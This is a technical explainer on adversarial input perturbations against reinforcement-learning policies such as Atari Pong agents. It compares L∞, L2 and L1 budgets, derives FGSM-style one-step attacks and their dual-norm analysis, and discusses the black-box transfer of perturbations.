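# L∞, L2 and L1 limits on adversarial perturbations in attacks on neural network policies

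## What does an attack on a neural network policy change?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning system's input, chosen to make the system's output worse. The idea comes from image recognition, where *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. A neural network that plays video games, moves a robot arm or steers a car is called a policy, a function that maps what an agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied adversarial perturbations to the screens that game-playing policies receive. A later survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ranks tampering with observations among the most studied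 attacks on such agents.

The attacker usually limits the size of the perturbation. The limit can apply to the largest change in any one input value (the L∞ norm), the perturbation's Euclidean length (the L2 norm) or the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), and the choice of norm determines what the attack looks like.

### Reward and return in Pong

Pong, the table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, is simple enough to illustrate most of the terms. According to Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the player controls the right-hand paddle against a computer-controlled opponent on the left and has six actions: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, and left with fire.

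Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a player by trial and error. Its standard terms appear in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it, here the Atari emulator. At each time step the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, chooses an action, and then receives a number called the reward. In Pong the reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent's own paddle, and 0 on all other steps, which are the great majority. One complete game is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the return ranges from −21 to +21.

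A successful attack lowers the policy's total reward, which Huang and colleagues reported without discounting, averaged over ten games. Training algorithms usually work with a discounted return instead, in which a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ slightly below 1.

### What the network receives

The Atari console produces 60 colour images a second, each 210 × 160 pixels. A policy normally receives a processed version of these frames. Huang and colleagues processed them as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) did in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with small differences. They converted each frame to grey, resized it to 84 × 84, rescaled the brightness values to run from 0 to 1, and gave the network the last four frames together. The input x is therefore a list of d = 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness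 levels, so one level is about 0.004 on this scale.

The network receives four frames because a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its motion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that several recent frames let the network infer approximate velocity without any memory of its own. An attacker who can alter all 28,224 values can change the older frames as well as the newest, and so can falsify both the ball's apparent motion and its position.

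The agent chooses an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats that action until the next choice, so the agent makes about fifteen decisions a second.

### DQN, TRPO and A3C

Huang and colleagues attacked policies trained with three algorithms. The policies all had the same network layout (two convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, followed by a layer of 256 units), so they differ in how they learned and in what their outputs mean.

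Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in a 2013 paper. The network estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the discounted return expected from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. It learns from random samples of a large store of past moves. During play, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which trains the action probabilities directly. It plays a batch of games, then raises the probability of the actions that did better than average. It limits each update so that the new probabilities stay close to the old ones, which makes learning more stable.

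*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, or asynchronous advantage actor-critic. Many copies of the agent play at once (18 in Huang and colleagues' runs) and pool what they learn. One output, the actor, gives action probabilities, and another, the critic, estimates the expected return from the current position. Training favours actions whose returns exceed the critic's estimate.

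DQN outputs a single best action, while TRPO and A3C output probabilities from which the agent samples its action. Despite this difference, TRPO and DQN score about the same at Pong. Schulman and colleagues report 20.9 for TRPO and 20.0 for DQN, compared with −3.0 for an expert human and −20.4 for random play. An attack that lowers a policy's score from 20.9 to about −20 therefore removes essentially all of the gain from training.

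### One step of the attack

The attacks covered here happen at test time, after training has finished. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks on deep learning by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), states the usual rule that the attacker may tamper with the input but not with the trained model or its training data.

1. The emulator holds the true state of the game, meaning the positions and speeds of the ball and both paddles. It draws the screen, and the preprocessing turns the last four screens into x.
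2. The attacker adds a perturbation η to x. Inside the emulator nothing has moved.
3. The network receives x + η and computes its Q-values or probabilities from that. If the attack works, a worse action comes out on top, say down where the policy would have gone up.
4. The emulator carries out the worse action from the true state, and any reward depends on the true state as well.
5. The next screen appears, and the attacker computes a new η for it.

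Huang and colleagues give the example of a DQN policy that plays Pong. It chooses a good action when the input is clean, but misses the ball and loses the point when the input is perturbed.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this arrangement in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their model, the agent acts on a false state, ν(s), while the environment continues from the true state, s. They give the example of a car whose GPS is slightly off, so it plans a sensible route from the wrong place and hits a wall. The model leaves out changes to the true state, which might also count as attacks on a policy. For example, an opponent might play unexpected shots, or an engineer might alter the weight of a robot's arm. Researchers study both cases, but with different tools.

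### Wrong moves and wrong labels

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by altering each input value by 0.007. The attack caused one error and did not make the next picture any harder to classify.

A policy's errors affect its later inputs. After a wrong move, the paddle is further from where it should be, and the next screen shows a worse position. Even if the attacker stopped then, the policy might be unable to reach the ball in time. It may also reach positions that were rare in training, where it plays worse even without an attack.

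Many wrong actions don't lower the score. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move out of position and back while the ball is travelling towards the opponent. An attack that changes half of a policy's actions could therefore do less harm than one that changes a few at the right moments, so the return is the right measure of harm, and the share of altered actions is at best a hint.

Zhang and colleagues put an upper limit on the damage. They compare the policy's action probabilities on a true state with its probabilities on any false state the attacker may show, and take the largest gap they can find (the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). The loss in expected discounted return is at most α times that gap, where

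α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward.

For γ = 0.99, the value Schulman and colleagues used on Atari, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. This is far too loose to predict a score, since discounted rewards of at most 1 cannot add up to more than 100 at that γ. The expression still shows that the closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count, and the more a small shift in the action probabilities can reduce the total reward. The shift affects both the reward at each step and the states that follow.

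### Finding the perturbation

Random noise makes a poor attack. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its effects on a network tend to cancel, because some of the random changes push the output one way and some the other. An attacker therefore has to know whether to raise or lower each input value.

The attacker needs a loss, a number that rises as the network's output gets worse. When a network classifies photographs, the loss compares its output with the correct label. Nobody has labelled the correct move for every screen of Pong, so Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy plays well and treated the action it gives the highest probability as the correct one. Their loss is the cross-entropy, which in this case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to that action. If the action is "up" and its probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If a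 perturbation cuts the probability to 0.3, the loss rises to 1.20.

Attacking DQN takes an extra step because it outputs Q-values, not action probabilities. A very small change to the input almost never changes the action DQN chooses, so a loss based on that action would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and the attacker couldn't use it to decide how to change the input. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. They used these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the policy still chose the action with the highest Q-value.

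The input gradient is the list of slopes that tells the attacker how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. For the Atari policies it has 28,224 entries. Backpropagation computes it in a single backward pass through the network, and this is the same procedure that training relies on. Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down, whereas the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to drive the loss up. For a small perturbation the rise in the loss is roughly the sum, over all the input values, of slope times change:

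J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_dη_d,

where J is the loss and g₁ to g_d are the slopes.

An attack can raise the loss without lowering the return. The loss measures how far the policy has moved from its top-ranked action, regardless of which action replaces it. In Pong, "right" and "right with fire" move the paddle identically, so swapping one for the other raises the loss but does not affect the game. Huang and colleagues knowingly accepted this kind of imprecision because they wanted an attack that needed little computation for exploratory work, even if it succeeded less often.

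### White-box and black-box attackers

Computing the input gradient of a network requires its weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target's weights and black-box otherwise. Yuan and colleagues describe a black-box attacker who can send inputs to an online service and read its answers, while the black-box attacker of Huang and colleagues has access to the game itself and can train policies on it. In one version, this attacker knows the target's training algorithm and network layout but not its random starting weights. In a harder version, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm either.

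Such an attacker computes η on a policy they trained themselves and uses it against the target. This works only if perturbations transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network also succeeds against another. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed transfer between image classifiers trained on different parts of a dataset. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reviews work that links transfer to how perturbations align with a model's weights, which similar models may share.

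Attacks usually lose some strength when they are transferred from one network to another. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed images of handwritten digits using a network's own gradient, the network misclassified 89.4% of them. When they used the gradient of a second network, which they had trained to resist attack, the first network misclassified 40.9%.

Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that their perturbations transferred between policies, with some loss of effect. Transfer was less certain for policies than for image classifiers, which often learn from much the same pictures. A policy generates its own training data by playing, and Huang and colleagues noted that two policies for the same game might rely on quite different features of the screen. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credits Behzadan and Munir with showing,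 also in 2017, that perturbations transfer between DQN policies of different architectures.

### Why the attacker needs a budget

So far, the only limit on η is that the input values must stay between 0 and 1. An attacker could therefore replace the whole screen, for instance with a recording of another game in which the ball is on the opposite side. The policy would lose, but so would a human player looking at the same recording, and we would learn nothing about neural networks from the loss.

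Zhang and colleagues note that with no bounds on the attacker "the problem can become trivial", and they give a three-state toy environment that comes close to this. The attacker always shows the agent a wrong state, and the policy that is best when observations are accurate collects no reward. A policy that ignores its input and acts at random does better. The researchers therefore restrict the attacker to states near the true one, such as those a real sensor might report by mistake, so that the observation remains meaningful though inaccurate. For images, a limit on size is also meant to make the change harder for a person to notice.

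Yuan and colleagues describe a search for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's label. This suits a single picture, which has one label to change. A game of Pong involves a long run of inputs and a score at the end, so it is more natural to fix the size of the perturbation in advance and measure how far the return falls. Huang and colleagues did this, so they had to decide how to measure the size of a change spread over 28,224 numbers.

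## What does each of the three norms allow an attacker to do?

A norm assigns a single size to a list of numbers. Write the perturbation as η = (η₁, η₂, …, η_d), with one entry for each of the d input values. The three norms are then

‖η‖∞ = the largest of |η₁|, |η₂|, …, |η_d|

‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + η₂² + … + η_d²)

‖η‖₁ = |η₁| + |η₂| + … + |η_d|

For an input with four values, the perturbation η = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) has an L∞ norm of 0.4, the size of its largest single change. Its L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its L1 norm is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

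All three come from one formula, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give as

‖η‖_p = (|η₁|^p + |η₂|^p + … + |η_d|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L1 or L2. As p grows, the largest entry makes up a larger share of the sum. The example's size is 0.402 at p = 10 and approaches 0.4 as p goes to infinity, which is why the limit is called L∞.

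The power p determines how heavily a norm counts large changes relative to small ones. A hundred changes of 0.01 have an L2 norm of 0.1, the same as one change of 0.1. Together, the hundred small changes have ten times the L1 norm of the single change but only a tenth of its L∞ norm. An L∞ limit is therefore best for an attacker making many small changes, and an L1 limit is best for one making a single large change.

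### Square, circle and diamond

The limits are easy to draw when the input has only two values. The horizontal axis shows the change to one value, the vertical axis shows the change to the other, and all three norms have the same limit, ε.

With two input values, the L∞ limit allows any perturbation in the square with corners at (±ε, ±ε). At a corner, both values have changed by the full ε. Leaving one value unchanged doesn't let the attacker change the other any further.

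The L1 limit allows perturbations within a diamond with corners at (±ε, 0) and (0, ±ε). The sizes of the two changes can add up to at most ε, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the other. The attacker can change one value by ε and leave the other alone, which is a corner of the diamond, or change each by ε/2, which is the midpoint of an edge.

The L2 limit allows any perturbation within a circle of radius ε. The attacker can change one value by ε, as with L1, but can also change both values by 0.71ε.

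Corners matter because the attacker usually uses the input gradient to approximate the loss as linear. Under that approximation, some corner of the L∞ square or L1 diamond always gives the highest loss.

With three input values, the L∞, L2 and L1 limits confine the perturbation to a cube, a ball and an octahedron respectively. These shapes differ more as the number of input values, d, grows. The L∞ shape has 2^d corners, each with every input value changed, while the L1 shape has only 2d corners, each with just one value changed.

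### A small total is not a small number of changes

Because of those corners, people often describe L1 attacks as attacks on a few pixels, but the L1 norm doesn't directly limit how many values change. The L0 count does. It is the number of nonzero entries in η, which is 2 for the example above. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that this count restricts how many pixels an attacker may alter but not by how much. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm, and the doubled example, (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), still has a count of 2.

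An L0 limit of 2 would let the attacker turn two values from black to white, but not change three values by 0.0001 each. An L1 limit of 0.7 restricts the total size of the changes, not the number of values changed. The attacker could divide the 0.7 between two values, as in the example, or change all four by 0.175.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much L1 attacks depend on large changes to single values. They kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any one value. They ran three L1 attacks against ordinary image classifiers, in 18 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. With caps of at most 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range, the attacks kept a median of 97% of the success they had without a cap.

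The caps are better evidence than that percentage, because for each combination the researchers picked the tightest cap that preserved at least 95%. None had to be looser than 32/255, and some were as tight as 2/255. The median largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. Shirian and colleagues calculate this effective number as ‖η‖₁² / ‖η‖₂², which equals k when k values change by the same amount. For (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) it is 0.49 / 0.25 = 1.96, just under 2 because the two changes differ slightly in size. Results varied more for classifiers trained to resist attack. The experiments did not include policies.

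An L1 limit tends to produce perturbations that change few values, but it doesn't guarantee this, because the number of changes also depends on the attacker's algorithm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an L1 attack, ℓ1-APGD, with AFW, which uses a nearly identical norm (p = 1.01). On most of the classifiers, ℓ1-APGD changed more values than AFW, even though its perturbations were sparser by a looser measure.

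### Matched budgets

Published limits differ greatly between norms. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) lists the usual limits as 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2, 24 for L1 and 360 for the L0 count. The L∞ limit applies to each value separately, while the L1 limit applies to the total change across all 3,072 values, so an L1 limit 765 times as large as the L∞ limit doesn't make the attacker 765 times stronger.

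The size of the input matters too. An L1 budget of 24 changes each value by 0.008 when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, but by less than 0.001 when spread evenly over the 28,224 values that an Atari policy receives.

Huang and colleagues set the L2 and L1 limits to the norms of a perturbation that uses all of the L∞ limit, ε, by moving each of the d input values by exactly ε. The L2 limit is therefore √(dε²) = ε√d, and the L1 limit is εd. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that an L∞ limit of ε corresponds to an Lp limit of ε × d^(1/p).

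The matched budgets apply the same cap, ε, to three different measures of the perturbation. The L∞ limit caps the largest absolute change. Dividing the L2 limit by √d gives a cap on the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change), and dividing the L1 limit by d gives a cap on the average absolute change. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) states its L1 limit directly as an average change per value, so the same figure can be used for pictures of any resolution.

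Matching limits across the three norms is a convention, and the usual CIFAR-10 limits do not follow it. An L∞ limit of 8/255 would match an L2 limit of 1.74, about three and a half times the usual figure, and an L1 limit of 96.4, about four times the usual figure.

### The budgets on an Atari screen

Huang and colleagues tested several settings, including ε = 0.001. With 28,224 input values, that setting limits the L2 norm of the perturbation to 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168.

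The L∞ attacker may change every pixel value by up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The researchers note that the altered screens become indistinguishable from the originals when converted to 8 bits. An attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers that enter the network, since a saved 8-bit image would lose the change.

The L2 attacker can add a perturbation with a length of at most 0.168. It can therefore change any single value by at most 0.168, or about 43 brightness levels, and only if it leaves every other value unchanged.

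The L1 attacker can change the input values by a total of 28.2. Each value can change by at most 1, the difference between black and white, so the attacker can switch 28 values, or 0.1% of the input, from black to white or from white to black.

The table shows how far the attacker could move each value if they changed a given number of values equally.

| Values changed | L∞ limit 0.001 | L2 limit 0.168 | L1 limit 28.2 |
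|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.168 | 1 (full range) |
| 28 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 1 (full range) |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| 28,224 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The budgets agree only in the last row, where the attacker changes every value, and they differ widely when the attacker changes only a few values by a large amount. For example, moving 28 values across their whole range gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 5.3, more than thirty times the matched L2 limit.

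The figure of 28 assumes that each value moves from one end of the range to the other. A mid-grey value can move by only 0.5 in either direction, so the attacker would have to change 56 of them to use the same budget. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) found that, for images whose brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best single L1 step changes on average more than twice as many values as the size of the budget. For a budget of 28.2, that would be more than 56 values, still only about 0.2% of the input.

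### Each matched budget contains the one before it

Every perturbation within the L∞ limit is also within the matched L2 limit, and every perturbation within the L2 limit is also within the matched L1 limit. The proof needs two inequalities:

‖η‖₁ ≤ √d × ‖η‖₂ and ‖η‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖η‖∞.

The inequality between L2 and L∞ holds because each of the d squared entries of η is at most ‖η‖∞². Their sum is therefore at most d × ‖η‖∞², and taking the square root gives ‖η‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖η‖∞.

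The inequality between L1 and L2 holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares (the difference is the variance, which can't be negative). Applying this to the d absolute changes gives (‖η‖₁ / d)² ≤ ‖η‖₂² / d. Taking square roots and multiplying by d then gives ‖η‖₁ ≤ √d ‖η‖₂.

If ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, then ‖η‖₂ ≤ ε√d, so η is within the L2 budget. If ‖η‖₂ ≤ ε√d, then ‖η‖₁ ≤ √d × ε√d = εd, so η is within the L1 budget. The L∞ set is therefore contained in the L2 set, and the L2 set in the L1 set. The brightness range doesn't change this, because it excludes the same perturbations from all three sets.

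In two dimensions, matching the limits reverses the order in which the three shapes nest. With equal limits, the diamond sits inside the circle and the circle inside the square. With matched limits, the square still has its corners at (±ε, ±ε), but the circle grows to pass through them and the diamond reaches 2ε along each axis. The areas are 4ε² for the square, 6.28ε² for the circle and 8ε² for the diamond. All three boundaries meet at the square's corners, where both values have changed by ε.

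The L1 attacker can use every perturbation available to the L2 or L∞ attacker, as well as others. The most damaging L1 perturbation is therefore at least as damaging as the best one available to either of the other attackers, though a quick gradient-based attack may not find it.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, deliberately chose limits for which no norm's set of allowed perturbations contains another's. They wanted classifiers that resist several norms at once, which is harder without containment. For L1 and L∞, avoiding containment requires an L1 limit larger than ε but smaller than εd. The matched L1 limit is exactly εd, the smallest at which the L1 set contains the whole L∞ set. With their limits and normally trained classifiers, no successful L1 or L∞ perturbation fell within the other norm's limit.

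Recent papers still convert an L∞ limit to an L2 limit by multiplying it by √d, where d is the number of values in the input. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, attacked neural networks that predict how regions of the human brain respond to pictures. Each picture was 224 × 224 in colour, or 150,528 values. Citing the inequality between the two norms, they set an L∞ limit of 3/255 and an L2 limit of 5. The exact product is about 4.6, so rounding made the L2 limit roughly 10% larger. The two attacks produced very similar results, with a correlation of 0.97, although the order of the networks from most to least sensitive changed slightly. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use the same conversion "to ensure fair comparison".

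### When an attacker would want each norm

Huang and colleagues use an L∞ limit when an attacker wants to change every input value by no more than a tiny amount. When it is better to change only a few values, they use an L1 limit, which tends to concentrate changes. They suggest L1 for cases where the changes need not be imperceptible. They give no specific reason for including L2.

An L∞ limit suits an attacker who wants the changes to go unnoticed by anyone watching the screen. Carlini and Wagner made the image classifier Inception v3 mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody could see. They add that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. An L2 limit keeps the overall change small but lets the attacker change some regions more than others, and McNeal and Ratan Murty observed that L2 perturbations can concentrate on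 the salient parts of an image. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers attacking policies commonly use L∞ for image inputs such as Atari screens and often prefer L2 when the input describes a physical state.

An L1 limit allows the attacker to draw a new object on the screen. When Huang and colleagues made their DQN policy miss the ball in Pong, one of their perturbations, computed under an L1 limit, added a fake ball below the real one.

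## What is the strongest attack under each norm?

The strongest attack is the perturbation η that raises the attacker's loss the most while staying within the budget. There is no general formula for it when the policy is a neural network, but the attacker can approximate it by treating the loss as linear near the current input x. The predicted rise in the loss is then g·η, the sum of each input value's slope times its change, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. One backward pass gives g, and some arithmetic then gives the η that makes g·η as large as the budget allows.

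### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues solved the L∞ case in 2014. An L∞ limit of ε gives every input value its own allowance, so the attacker can choose each change separately. The product g_iη_i is largest when η_i has the same sign as g_i and the full size ε. The best perturbation is therefore

η = ε × sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is ε‖g‖₁. Steep inputs and nearly flat ones change by the same amount.

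The idea came from linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If there are d inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the attack moves the output by εmd. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. If an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs is treated as approximately linear, an attack that changes each input by 0.001 has the same effect as changing one input of average weight by 28.2. If all the weights were the same size, random changes of ±0.001 would typically have an effect √28,224 = 168 times smaller.

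Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the estimate that the effect of FGSM grows in proportion to d, the number of inputs. Networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, of a size proportional to 1/√d, so at that stage the effect grows like √d.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression because the loss depends only on one weighted sum of the inputs, and pushing that sum as far as possible in the wrong direction maximizes the loss. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. FGSM is only an approximation for deeper networks, but at ε = 0.1 it still made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

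### The L2 and L1 versions

Under an L2 limit, a larger change to one input leaves less for the others. The sum g·η equals ‖g‖₂ × ‖η‖₂ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. The cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when the two point the same way. With the matched L2 limit of ε√d, the best perturbation is

η = ε√d × g / ‖g‖₂.

Each input changes in proportion to its slope, and the loss rises by ε√d‖g‖₂.

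Under an L1 limit, every unit of budget buys a rise equal to the slope of the input it goes to. The attacker should spend all of it on the steepest input. With the matched limit of εd, the loss rises by εd‖g‖∞, where ‖g‖∞ is the largest slope. (This ignores the limits on brightness, which change the L1 attack a good deal.)

Huang and colleagues call all three attacks FGSM (fast gradient sign method), although the L2 version uses the size of each gradient component as well as its sign.

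### Dual norms

In all three cases, the loss rises by the budget multiplied by a norm of the gradient. This is the L1 norm under an L∞ limit, the L∞ norm under an L1 limit, and the L2 norm under an L2 limit.

The dual norm of g is the largest value that g·η can take when η has a size of at most 1, measured in the norm that defines the limit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, an attack with an Lp limit of ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where ‖g‖_q is the dual norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

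L∞ pairs with L1 because the limit determines which slopes the attacker can use. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change every input a little and gain from every slope, so the attack's strength depends on the sum of the slopes' sizes. Under an L1 limit, the attacker can put the whole change into the steepest input, so only the largest slope matters.

With matched budgets, all three rises are εd multiplied by some summary of the slopes, ignoring their signs:

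| Limit | Predicted rise in the loss | The same rise as a multiple of εd |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε‖g‖₁ | mean slope |
| L2 | ε√d‖g‖₂ | root-mean-square slope |
| L1 | εd‖g‖∞ | largest slope |

A mean is never larger than a root mean square, which is never larger than the maximum. The predicted rises therefore rank L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1 for any network and input. The matched budgets imply the same ranking, because the L∞ budget lies inside the L2 budget, which lies inside the L1 budget.

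### Concentrated and even gradients

The size of the gap depends on the gradient. For an input with four values and ε = 0.1, the matched limits are 0.1 for L∞, 0.2 for L2 and 0.4 for L1.

| Gradient | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2, 1, 1) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.17, −0.09, 0.04, 0.04) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rise in the loss | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.60 |
| (2, −2, 2, 2) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) |
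| Rise in the loss | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both gradients have a mean absolute slope of 2, so the L∞ attack does equally well on each. The L1 attack does twice as well as the L∞ attack on (4, −2, 1, 1), because the steepest slope is twice the mean. On (2, −2, 2, 2), where all the slopes are equally steep, the L1 attack only matches the L∞ attack, and any split of the L1 budget of 0.4 works equally well if the signs are right.

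The gap between the norms therefore measures how concentrated the gradient is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise note that when all the slopes are similar in size, matched attacks have similar effects under every norm.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measure how concentrated the gradient g is with (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)², a quantity adapted from quantum mechanics. Shirian and colleagues use the same formula for the effective number of changed values. It equals 2.9 for the gradient (4, −2, 1, 1) and 4 for (2, −2, 2, 2).

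Dividing this ratio by d and taking the square root gives the L∞ attack's rise as a fraction of the L2 attack's. For (4, −2, 1, 1) the result is 0.85, which matches 0.80 / 0.94. The L1 attack's rise divided by the L∞ attack's equals the steepest slope divided by the mean slope, which can't be calculated from the ratio above.

### One formula for every norm

Mehouachi and Jabari also give a one-step attack for a general Lp limit of ε:

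η_i = ε × sign(g_i) × (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q − 1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

At p = 2, q is also 2 and the exponent is 1, which gives the L2 attack. As p goes to infinity, q goes to 1 and the exponent goes to 0. Every input with a nonzero slope then changes by the same amount, and the formula becomes FGSM.

Intermediate values of p give attacks between those for L1, L2 and L∞. For p = 4, the matched limit in the example is 0.1 × 4^(1/4) = 0.141. The formula gives changes of 0.124, −0.098, 0.078 and 0.078 to the four values, which raise the loss by 0.85, compared with 0.80 for L∞ and 0.94 for L2.

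Mehouachi and Jabari state the formula for p of 2 or more. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, had already derived an equivalent formula and taken its limit as p approaches 1. In that limit, the exponent grows without bound and the whole perturbation budget goes to the input with the steepest gradient.

### Filling pixels in order of slope

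On an Atari screen, the L1 attacker can't put the whole budget on one input. At ε = 0.001 the budget is 28.2, and no value can move by more than 1. The attacker has to spread the budget as follows:

1. Sort the inputs by the size of their slope, steepest first.
2. Move the steepest input as far as it can go, up to 1 if its slope is positive and down to 0 if its slope is negative.
3. Do the same with the next steepest, and continue until the budget runs out. The last input gets whatever is left.

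Croce and Hein proved in *Mind the Box* that this is the best possible L1 perturbation when the loss is linear. Suppose a perturbation uses some of its budget on one input while an input with a steeper slope still has room to move. Shifting a small amount t of the budget from the shallower input to the steeper one leaves the L1 norm unchanged and raises the loss by t times the difference between their slopes, so the original perturbation can't be the best one. The best perturbation must therefore move the inputs to their limits in order, steepest first, until the budget runs out.

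Suppose the four inputs in the example start at (0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9), and the gradient is again (4, −2, 1, 1). The first input can rise by only 0.3 before it reaches the upper limit of 1, which adds 1.2 to the loss. The remaining 0.1 of the L1 budget lowers the second input, which adds 0.2. The loss therefore rises by 1.4 instead of 1.6. The L∞ and L2 attacks are unaffected because their changes all fit within the range.

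Even a small change can push a pixel outside the valid range if the pixel is already black or white. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can simply clip such changes, because the limit applies to each input separately. Clipping an L2 perturbation makes it smaller than the limit allows, so it is no longer the best one.

If the steepest inputs can all move across the full range, the filling rule has the L1 attacker on Atari change 28 of the 28,224 inputs, or 0.1%. The predicted rise is 28.2 times the mean slope of those inputs, compared with 28.2 times the mean slope of all inputs for the L∞ attack. The L1 attack's estimated advantage is therefore the mean slope of the steepest 0.1% of inputs divided by the mean slope of all inputs.

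If the slopes followed a bell curve centred on zero, this ratio would be about 4.5, while the L2 attack would beat the L∞ attack by only 25%. A trained policy's slopes could be far more concentrated than that in a game like Pong, where most of the screen is empty. Twenty-eight values are enough to redraw a patch of about five by five pixels in one frame, or seven pixels in each of the four frames, so an L1 attacker can draw a small fake ball.

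Huang and colleagues describe the same filling rule, but they order the inputs by the gradient with respect to θ, the network's weights. That gradient has one entry for each weight and none for the pixels, so it can't be used to rank the pixels. They evidently mean the gradient with respect to x, which appears in their L∞ and L2 formulas.

### When the straight line is wrong

Huang and colleagues justify the linear approximation by noting that deep networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to networks being designed to be nearly linear, which makes them easier to train. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), for example, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In experiments on image classifiers, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear part of the loss accounted for most of the effect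 of their attacks, though they warn that other terms could dominate for changes of finite size.

This matters most for L1. In the Atari example, the L∞ attack relies on each slope staying constant while the input changes by 0.001, whereas the L1 attack relies on it for changes of up to 1, a thousand times as large. A slope may flatten out long before that, which wastes the rest of the budget used on that input.

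The next term in the approximation accounts for curvature and grows with the square of the perturbation's length. The squared length is 28,224 × 0.001² = 0.028 for the L∞ attack and about 28 for the L1 attack. If the loss curves about equally in both directions, the curvature term is about a thousand times larger for L1, while the linear term may be only a few times larger.

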